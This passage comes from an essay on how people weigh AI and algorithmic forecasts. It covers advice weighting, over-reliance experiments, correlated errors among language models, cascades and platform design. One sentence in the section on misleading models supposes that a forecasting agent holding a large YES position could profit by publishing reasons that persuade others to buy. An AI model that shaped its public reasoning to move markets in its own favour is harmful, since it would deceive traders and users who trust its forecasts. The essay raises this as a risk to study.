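Abeliuk and colleagues split people into a more skilled and a less skilled half, based on a separate set of questions. In a regression that controlled for other factors, the more skilled half gave the machine a weight of about 0.15 and the less skilled half about 0.07. The more skilled forecasters also gave it noticeably more weight on questions where it did well compared with people. Among the less skilled, this tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance.

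Both halves gave the machine more weight when it reinforced what they already believed. Someone at 70% would move further towards a forecast of 80% than towards one of 60%. This tendency was stronger among the less skilled, and simulations suggested that it reduced accuracy mainly when the machine's forecast was poor. Forecasters also gave the machine slightly less weight on harder questions, the opposite of the pattern in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*.

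A weight of 0.14 may have been about right rather than severe underuse, because the statistical models were sometimes less accurate than the people. In the simulations, giving the models more weight improved accuracy on questions where they were good, but reduced it by somewhat more where they were bad. The estimate is also a group average, and it can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own view.

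#### Did accuracy rise?

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial with 398 questions, run from April to November 2019. The researchers randomly assigned 547 paid forecasters to three versions of SAGE. Another 538 people from the same recruitment pool used a separate platform with no charts or models. The scores below are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, so lower is better and zero is about average.

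| What forecasters could see | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or models (separate platform) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Past data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Past data and a model's forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Past data and models they could adjust | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

People who could see a model's forecast did slightly better than those who saw only past data, but people with no charts or models had the best mean and median scores. Those with models were ahead only at the 25th percentile, among the better scores. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the models helped skilled forecasters but not average ones.

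This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The people without charts used a different platform, which may have affected their forecasts in other ways. The scores of those who saw a fixed model forecast also varied more, which alone can improve the 25th percentile. Abeliuk and colleagues' finding is better evidence that skill matters, because they measured skill on other questions.

The SAGE forecasters could adjust the models but rarely did, and having the option made little difference. In Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier experiments, by contrast, a small amount of control made people much more willing to use an algorithm.

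SAGE did better as a whole. Its best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.307, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.340 for the best combination from the separate platform. However, SAGE's combination included forecasts from both platforms, so it drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a better method of combining human forecasts produced about 31% of the advantage. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought this to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts directly supplied the rest. The gain from adding SAGE's forecasters may have come partly from the models they had seen and partly from having more people.

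When the comparison was limited to questions with a strong model, the combined forecast of people who could see model forecasts was 6% more accurate than that of people who couldn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

So there was little sign of automation bias in the IARPA trials. But forecasters saw the machine's forecast as a line on a chart, with no reasons given and no way to ask about it, and its record was only moderately good.

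### A stock-price algorithm that was worse than its users

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, tested what happens when the algorithm is clearly bad. They showed 288 students at Osaka University charts with a year of prices for unnamed shares and asked them to forecast the price 30 days after each chart ended. The students made their own forecasts, saw an algorithm's, and then submitted final forecasts, earning more if these were accurate.

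The researchers told the students their algorithm's average error, which was about 4.9% for the half with a good algorithm and 18.4% for the half with a bad one. Some students first practised on ten charts, with an average error of about 8%, and learned how accurate they had been. The others went straight to the main task.

In one part of the experiment, students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's for each share. Those with the bad algorithm did as follows:

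| What students learned in practice | How often they chose the algorithm | Average error of first forecasts | Average error of final forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 48% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| Their own accuracy | 20% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Their own and the algorithm's accuracy | 28% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

All three groups would have done better without the algorithm. The same was true in another part of the experiment, where students could submit any number. Those who hadn't practised gave the bad algorithm a weight of 0.47, almost as much as the 0.52 that other students gave the good one. Practice cut the weight on the bad algorithm to 0.17.

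The students without practice had read that the algorithm was off by 18.4%, but they had nothing to compare this with. They rated their own forecasts as slightly less accurate than the algorithm's, whichever algorithm they were given. Much of their over-reliance therefore came from not knowing how accurate their own forecasts were.

That can't explain the weight of 0.17 among students who knew their own accuracy. With the announced error, the formula for the best weight would give this algorithm only about 0.1 even if its errors were unrelated to the students', and less if they overlapped.

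Tse and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of over-reliance in these forecasting trials, because they recorded first forecasts and used an algorithm that was worse than its users. The students also had no private information about the companies that the algorithm might have missed. The experiment suggests comparing an agent's record with one's own, or the market's, on the same questions, because an average Brier score of 0.15 is hard to interpret by itself.

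### An assistant designed to be wrong

Language models can also discuss a question, which may make their mistakes more persuasive. In the main forecasting trial with such assistants, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. Some participants had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo and instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The comparison group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

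The researchers also asked the two GPT-4 assistants for direct answers. This table compares those answers with the participants' errors, measured in units that make the six questions comparable:

| Quantity | Good assistant's answer | Flawed assistant's answer | Error, comparison group | Error with good assistant | Error with flawed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
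| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a research site | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
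| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

On average, errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the flawed one. The difference between the two assistants wasn't significant, even though the flawed one's direct answers were worse on every question.

Part of this comes from one question about the bitcoin network's hash rate, or computing power, which is an enormous number. Some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the flawed assistant gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, errors were 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the flawed one. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results, so the analysis without it needs replication.

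The flawed assistant still helped without that question. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation may be that both assistants gave people a rough idea of how large the answer should be. Participants could type any number, and someone who has no idea how many flights operate in a day may be wrong by a factor of ten, so an answer that is 46% too high would be a large improvement. This benefit would be much smaller in a prediction market, where everyone already knows that the answer lies between 0% and 100% and can see a price.

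Participants may also have discounted some of the flawed assistant's answers as implausible. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because participants didn't record a forecast before consulting the assistant. It didn't always protect them, since the flawed assistant's users did worse than the comparison group on the rouble question.

The trial therefore doesn't show that the quality of an agent's forecasts is unimportant. It also doesn't show that people forecast better with a flawed assistant than with no AI, since everyone had some kind of language model.

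### Adopting wrong answers from language models

Experiments on general reasoning test over-reliance more directly, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong and let them consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly. People with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

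*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found a similar effect on confidence in an experiment with 1,364 participants. Seeing a language model's answers made people more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. For a trader, this could be worse than a wrong forecast alone, because confident traders bet more. Under the Kelly rule, someone buying at 60 cents would spend 12.5% of their money if they believed the probability was 65%, and 50% if they believed it was 80%.

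Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with prepared answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. A metro agent that links to the safety report may therefore be safer to use than one that only describes it well.

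A model that tries to mislead people can do more damage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a language model or a paid human tried to talk them into right or wrong answers. The questions included short-range forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day. The language model was more persuasive than the humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. An ordinary forecasting agent is not told to persuade anyone, but one that holds a large YES position would profit if its published reasons persuaded others to buy.

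These experiments probably overstate how common over-reliance would be with a good agent, because the researchers arranged for many more wrong answers than such an agent would give. On the other hand, a person can check the answer to a puzzle by thinking about it again, but a bad forecast may look reasonable until the outcome is known.

### Skill and effort when the agent is usually right

A better agent makes fewer errors but gives people less reason to look for them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters who assessed job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI put in less effort, were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically, and were less accurate than those with a lower-quality one.

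This won't happen with every improvement. If an agent is good enough, a person who copies it will beat a person who works hard with a poor one. The danger is greatest when the agent is good enough to discourage people from checking it but still makes errors that a careful person would catch.

People may also lose skills they stop using. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the decline. There appears to be no comparable long-term study of forecasters.

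Forecasters could lose skill without noticing, because measuring skill takes many resolved questions. Someone who adopts an agent's number every time also has no new forecasts of their own to score. Their published record may improve while they get worse at forecasting without the agent.

#### Does paying for accuracy help?

Money doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. Tse and colleagues paid students for accuracy, but the students still used the bad algorithm too much. Bonuses made no significant difference for the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues. Shaw and Nave found that paying people for each correct answer and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but wrong AI answers still made people less accurate. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy.

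Incentives can motivate people to check a forecast, but they don't help someone who can't tell a good forecast from a bad one. Feedback in prediction markets is also poor. If the metro line has a 60% chance of opening on time, a reader who copies the agent's 75% and buys YES at 60 cents loses only trading costs on average, so the mistake hardly shows up in the reader's profits.

Skipping a check can also be sensible. Suppose an agent misreads the settlement rules in 2% of markets, and each mistake costs a trader 40% of the stake on average. Reading the rules then saves an average of 80 cents on a 100-dollar bet and 40 dollars on a 5,000-dollar bet. A few minutes of reading may not be worth it for the small bet but clearly is for the large one. The trader should still check some of the small bets, because the error rate could rise to 10% after the developer changes the model, and the trader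 would have no other way of knowing.

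## What happens to the crowd when many people follow the same agents

One reader who copies the metro agent's forecast hardly changes the crowd's forecast, but when thousands of people copy it, the market price and every average of their opinions move towards it. Copying on that scale can make the crowd less accurate even while it makes each person more accurate.

Crowds forecast well largely because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel when someone averages their forecasts. For squared errors the gain is exact:

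squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

If two people forecast 50% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores a better 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the square of each forecast's 20-point distance from that average. Following a good agent reduces people's own errors, but it also makes their forecasts more alike, so averaging them helps less.

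Suppose 100 people make forecasts that are each typically 10 percentage points away from the right probability. Their errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they read some of the same news. An agent's forecast is typically 7 points off, and its errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The table shows what happens if everyone moves their forecast the same share of the way towards the agent's.

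| Weight everyone gives the agent | One person's typical error | Typical error of the crowd's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.3 | 7.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Two thirds | 5.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 1 | 7 points | 7 points |

Each person does best by giving the agent's forecast a weight of about two thirds. But if everyone does this, the crowd's average forecast is slightly worse than if nobody had looked at the agent's. A weight of 0.3 is best for the crowd, so some deference still helps. If everyone defers fully, the average is just the agent's forecast, and the 100 people add nothing to it.

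### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

There is a simple formula for how much a crowd loses when its members make similar mistakes. If *n* equally accurate people have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, averaging their forecasts reduces the squared error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters would:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys in 1965. To derive the formula, let *s* be each person's average squared error. Squaring the sum of *n* people's errors gives *n* squares, which average *s*, and *n*(*n* − 1) products of two people's errors, which average *rs*. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the squared error of the crowd's average forecast, *s*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. If the forecasters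 were independent, that error would be *s* divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the number of independent forecasters gives the formula.

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit for a huge crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

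However large the crowd, it is equivalent to at most 1 / *r* independent forecasters, so adding people soon helps very little. In the earlier example, moving two thirds of the way to the agent raises the correlation of people's errors from 0.2 to 0.73. This reduces the 100 people from the equivalent of 4.8 independent forecasters to 1.4.

A crowd with a low effective number can still be accurate. A hundred copies of a superb forecaster's prediction average to that same prediction, so the crowd is as accurate as the forecaster.

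### How alike the models' errors are

People who consult different agents would keep some of their diversity if those agents made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether they do, using 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability after reading only the question and its background. Spiro subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast and calculated how strongly the models' errors were correlated.

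The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. The models may have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro also calculated the mean without 154 questions on which all three were nearly certain and correct, and got 0.78.

By the formula, three such models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro says about 1.3, but that is the limit for a very large number of models. All three also overestimated the probability of YES by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they share.

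#### Luck also makes errors look alike

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because luck affects everyone's errors in the same way. Spiro's method would give two perfect forecasters a correlation of exactly 1.

Luck alone could produce a correlation of 0.77. Suppose luck adds 0.10 to every forecaster's Brier score, and each forecaster's own mistakes, which are independent of everyone else's, add 0.03. The correlation is then 0.10 / 0.13, or 0.77. Averaging three of these forecasters would still cut the avoidable 0.03 to 0.01, because their mistakes are independent.

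Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, judging by Spiro's other numbers. The three models had an average Brier score of 0.175, and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions. The crowd's score includes its own mistakes as well as luck, so luck can't account for much more than 0.084. If luck accounted for all 0.084, avoidable mistakes would make up the other 0.091 of the models' score. The error the models shared was about 0.77 × 0.175 = 0.135, which leaves 0.051 after subtracting luck. The correlation of their avoidable mistakes would then be 0.051 / 0.091, or roughly 0.55, which is still high and would make the three models worth about 1.4 forecasters.

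Spiro also says that errors among human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. This range comes from a 2014 paper, and Spiro didn't measure it on these questions, where the same chance outcomes would have made people's errors more correlated too. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) makes a fairer comparison because it applies the same measure to both groups. Its Q-statistic is closer to 1 the more two respondents get the same items wrong, and it averaged 0.39 among people and 0.86 among language models. Combining answers raised people's score from 0.55 to 0.61 and the models' from 0.61 to 0.65. Models' errors do seem to be much more alike than people's, though Spiro's comparison can't show by how much.

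#### Newer models and copies of one model

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of Spiro's error correlation for the newest forecasting agents, but there is evidence that more recent models make similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

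The researchers then tried 101 ways to divide five forecasts among the models. The best team contained two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact differences are uncertain.

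Douven found something similar with 15 models. A formula trained to combine their forecasts tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors and hardly favoured the accurate ones. Its Brier score was 0.241, so, unlike the plain average, it did slightly better than always saying 50%.

Sports forecasts are even more alike. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The correlation between forecasts would also be high if all seven models were right. But averaging the seven forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, so the models disagreed too little for averaging to help much.

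Better models may make the problem worse. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 350 language models which found that more capable models make more correlated errors. In forecasting, some of this would happen anyway, because as forecasters make fewer mistakes, more of their remaining error comes from luck in how events turn out, which affects them all.

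Begin and colleagues also built simulated markets in which copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70% of the time. Mixing models from different developers helped. Their errors had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

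The researchers blame much of the similarity on preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people rate highly. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. But many of the quiz questions are about common misconceptions, so models may share more errors on them than they would in forecasting.

Agreement isn't always harmful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which language-model traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share grew, the price moved closer to the asset's true value. But the models had accurate information and the traders they replaced had none. The result may not hold when models replace people with first-hand knowledge, such as commuters who have seen the station.

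#### Can models correct each other?

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models answered 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their own. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one of these models. The table shows the change in the log loss of the group's median forecast. Log loss measures error, so a negative number is an improvement.

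| Group | Background information | Change in log loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Different for each | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Exchanging forecasts seems to have helped different models slightly, by about 4%, but didn't help copies of the same model. Another copy's forecast adds little information because it probably contains the same mistake. The evidence is weak, because only one of the four results is significant, and that one would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests.

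The background information made no significant difference to accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether models benefit from pooling different facts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models herd less when each receives different evidence. Someone who wants a second AI opinion should therefore ask a different model, preferably one that has searched different sources, rather than the same one again.

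### Has the human crowd already moved?

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts (the correlation was 0.20), but that could happen without anyone asking a chatbot, because people and models both tend to be closer to the truth when they have more information. After Spiro controlled for the outcome, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models was associated with a move of only 0.2 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from them to 0.7 points towards them.

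This is weak evidence that the crowd was unaffected. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro calculates that an 80% chance would require about 500 questions. The Metaculus median may also not change if only a minority of forecasters copy a chatbot.

The dates are an even bigger problem. The test covers only the first few months of ChatGPT, and the model forecasts come from 2025, so people in early 2023 could not have consulted these models. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about crowds in late 2026, when even Metaculus's Pro Forecasters use language models.

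Finally, Spiro tested whether people and models were too optimistic about the same subjects. Across five subjects, their biases had a correlation of 0.87 on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 on later ones. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but the change in correlation was far from statistically significant, and luck may again explain part of the similarity. If unusually many technology questions happened to resolve NO, people and models would both look too optimistic about technology.

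### How copying hides what people know

People can sensibly ignore useful private information, and economists call the result an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance and YES costs 50 cents. An agent that picks the right side 70% of the time buys YES. Ten traders then choose a side one after another, each with private evidence that points to the right side 60% of the time.

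The first trader's evidence points to NO. The agent's purchase multiplies the odds of YES by 7/3 and the trader's evidence divides them by 1.5, which leaves a 61% chance of YES, so the trader buys YES. A trader whose evidence pointed to YES would have reached 78% and also bought, so later traders learn nothing from the purchase about the first trader's evidence. Each of them is therefore in the same position as the first, and all ten buy YES.

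If eight of the ten had evidence for NO, the combined evidence of all ten and the agent would put the chance of YES at 17%. But an observer would see eleven purchases of YES and none of NO, and would estimate the chance at above 99% if they treated each purchase as separate evidence.

This depends on two features of the example. First, the traders revealed only which side they chose. If they had published their estimates of 61% or 78%, the others could have worked out what each of them knew. Second, the price stayed at 50 cents. If the agent's purchase had pushed it to 70 cents, the traders at 61% would have bought NO, and the price would have reflected their evidence.

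A moving price therefore protects a market from cascades, as long as people compare it with their own estimate. Someone who automatically copies an agent's trades doesn't make this comparison. If the copied purchases raise the price, other people may treat the rise as further support for the agent. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates traders who revise their valuations towards the price. In the simulation, this habit corrects their errors quickly if the price is right, but adds to the effect of manipulation.

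### Experiments on social influence

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing.

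Students who saw other people's answers moved their own estimates closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more or less accurate. The paper's title therefore overstates the result. By the identity at the start of this section, if a group's estimates become less diverse and its combined error stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average.

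The harm was mainly to people trying to judge how reliable the group was. The truth was more often near the edge of the range of answers, or outside it, and the students had become more confident. Someone who sees 12 similar forecasts may think they are accurate when the forecasters agree only because they have seen each other's numbers.

Other experiments found that social influence can help. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, connected people in different networks and had them estimate quantities such as calorie content. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones. A popular agent would create a very centralised network, because everybody hears from it.

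*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Giving one person more influence improved group estimates when the first guesses included a few that were far too high, because it reduced the damage from those guesses, but made estimates worse when the first guesses were spread more evenly.

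Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so one wild forecast distorts an average much less than a guess that is a thousand times too high. A dominant agent would therefore help a prediction market only if it were accurate. People may follow an agent because it has a good record, whereas the person at the centre of Almaatouq and colleagues' model is there by chance.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* comes closest to testing this with AI. Its researchers expected that a shared assistant would make the group's combined forecast worse, but they found no consistent effect. Without the confusing question about bitcoin's computing power, the results were:

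| | Average individual error | Group's median score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Flawed assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The flawed assistant made individuals more accurate but the group less accurate. However, this result comes from only five questions, and the paper is unclear about how the group was scored. The score could be the error of the median forecast, which would measure the crowd's accuracy, or the median of individual errors, which would not.

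### Who will gather new information?

If everyone defers to the agent, nobody has a reason to visit the metro station. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made the general argument about markets in 1980. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering more, so people would stop paying for research and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore be wrong often enough for traders to recover the cost of the research needed to correct them. This is one answer to the puzzle Milgrom and Stokey left open.

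Suppose everyone has deferred to the metro agent, so YES costs 75 cents. The reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the station has tracks. The line has a 90% chance of opening on time with tracks and a 15% chance without them, so the overall chance is 75%. A visit would show whether the tracks are there. If they are, the reader can buy YES for 75 cents when it is worth 90. If they aren't, the reader can buy NO for 25 cents when it is worth 85. The average profit is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 24 cents per contract.

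If the trip costs 30 dollars in time and fares, the reader must trade at least 125 contracts at about these prices to recover that. This may be easy in a busy market, but it may be impossible in a small one because the reader's own purchases would soon move the price. If somebody else has already visited and traded, the price will be near 90 or 15 cents, and a second visit will earn nothing.

Widespread deference partly corrects itself, because the more people follow the agent, the longer its mistakes stay in the price and the more someone can earn by finding them. But this works only for facts that cost little to discover compared with the money available in the market. The correction is even weaker on sites like Metaculus, where most of the reward for a good forecast is a place on a leaderboard.

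Agents also depend on information that other people produce, including journalists' reports, opinion polls and often market prices. If traders copy the agent while the agent copies the price, neither adds any information, even though they appear to agree.

### A forecast to act on and a forecast to contribute

People can avoid much of the conflict between what helps the individual and what helps the crowd by keeping two forecasts. They should act on one that uses everything they know, including the agent's forecast. The forecast they contribute to a pool is usually most useful if they make it before seeing the agent's.

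If the 100 people from the first table all move two thirds of the way to the agent's forecast, each is typically 5.7 points off. Suppose instead that they report the forecasts they made before seeing the agent's, and whoever runs the pool averages these and combines the average with the agent's forecast, giving the agent a weight of 0.3. The combined forecast is typically 3.8 points off. Everyone can then act on it and do better than they could by consulting the agent alone.

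*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this on ten datasets, mostly from outside forecasting, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. A person and an AI judged each case separately. If they disagreed, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer broke the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

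The reason was that advised people changed their minds too rarely. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person did worse, rejecting its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the tie-breaking method used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and some of its advantage may come from the extra opinion.

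A poll can collect independent forecasts by asking for them before showing people anything else, or by hiding the consensus, as the earnings-forecasting site Estimize has done. A market can't easily do this, because a trade both contributes to the price and puts the trader's own money at risk.

Suppose the metro reader's independent forecast is 45%, and it rises to 65% after the reader considers the agent's view. YES costs 60 cents. To contribute the independent forecast, the reader would have to buy NO for 40 cents while believing it is worth 35, an expected loss of 5 cents per contract. Buying YES has an expected profit of 5 cents. The reader therefore has a financial incentive to follow the agent, even if the price already reflects the agent's view.

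Polls that score each person's accuracy create a milder version of the same problem. Someone who believes 65% but enters 45% adds 0.04 to their expected Brier score. A poll avoids this only if it doesn't score people at all or scores them on a second forecast, made after they have seen the agent's.

Traders who use the agent well don't need to keep two forecasts. If the price already reflects the agent's view, and each trader adjusts the price only for facts that the agent and the other traders lack, every trade adds new information. The reader who has seen that there are no tracks will buy NO, however good the agent's record is. The price loses information when people who know something useful see the agent's forecast and decide not to trade.

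## How platform design changes reliance on agents

What a platform shows people, and when, affects whether they contribute what they know. A site can hide an agent's forecast until users have entered their own, list what the agent has read, publish its track record, or let users copy its trades with one click.

A design change may make people follow the agent more, or less, on everything. It may also help them tell its good forecasts from its bad ones, which is much more useful. Suppose an agent is right about 80 of 100 contracts, and a user follows it on half of them, picked at random. The user then follows 40 good forecasts and 10 bad ones. A warning that makes the user follow a fifth fewer forecasts, good and bad alike, reduces these numbers to 32 and 8, so the user avoids two mistakes but misses eight good forecasts. A design that helps the user spot bad forecasts might reduce the bad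 ones followed to 4 while keeping all 40 good ones.

Nearly all the evidence on these designs comes from outside prediction markets, so applying it to trading agents takes some guesswork.

### Asking for the user's forecast first

The best field evidence on timing comes from Estimize, a site where people forecast the earnings per share that companies are about to announce. About a third of the users in the study were financial analysts, and the rest included students and people from other industries. Before making a forecast, users could open a page that showed the current consensus and every individual forecast.

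In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used the site's logs to see who had opened that page. For each of 2,127 earnings announcements, they compared the average forecast of people who had looked with that of people who hadn't. Looking made individuals more accurate, but the average of those who hadn't looked was closer to the truth 59% of the time. This could simply be because people looked when they knew little about the company.

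To rule that out, Da and Huang ran experiments with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the consensus and other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. These "blind" users could still see Wall Street analysts' forecasts. They paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a different user who could see the full page.

Individually, the blind forecasts were less accurate by about a fifth of a cent per share. But they were also more varied, and their average was more accurate than the average of the paired forecasts for 62 of 103 announcements. If hiding the forecasts made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that hiding them improves the average.

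Blind users saw the full page as soon as they had entered a forecast, and could then revise it. In a pilot with 13 stocks, Da and Huang estimated that people moved about 53% of the way towards the consensus, a weight on advice of 0.53. The average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, with 133 forecasts, the gap was a hundredth of a cent. But the revised forecasts were almost 3 cents better for the drug company Gilead, and the two stocks where revision helped offset the ten where it hurt, so both sets of forecasts had the same average error in cents.

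Convinced by the results, Estimize began hiding forecasts from everyone in November 2015. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the switch. Something else may have changed in the meantime, but the improvement wasn't just due to more people joining, because it remained when Da and Huang compared averages of similar numbers of forecasts.

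Estimize hid people's forecasts, not an AI's. Hiding a popular agent's forecast would probably matter at least as much, judging by another of Da and Huang's findings. People gave their own information less weight when the page included a forecast from an influential user, defined by how often others viewed that user's forecasts. Influential users were no more accurate than anyone else. Their effect was greatest when they forecast early, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd*. An agent can forecast every question within minutes of its opening, so its forecast would often be the first that everyone sees.

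#### Making people wait or commit

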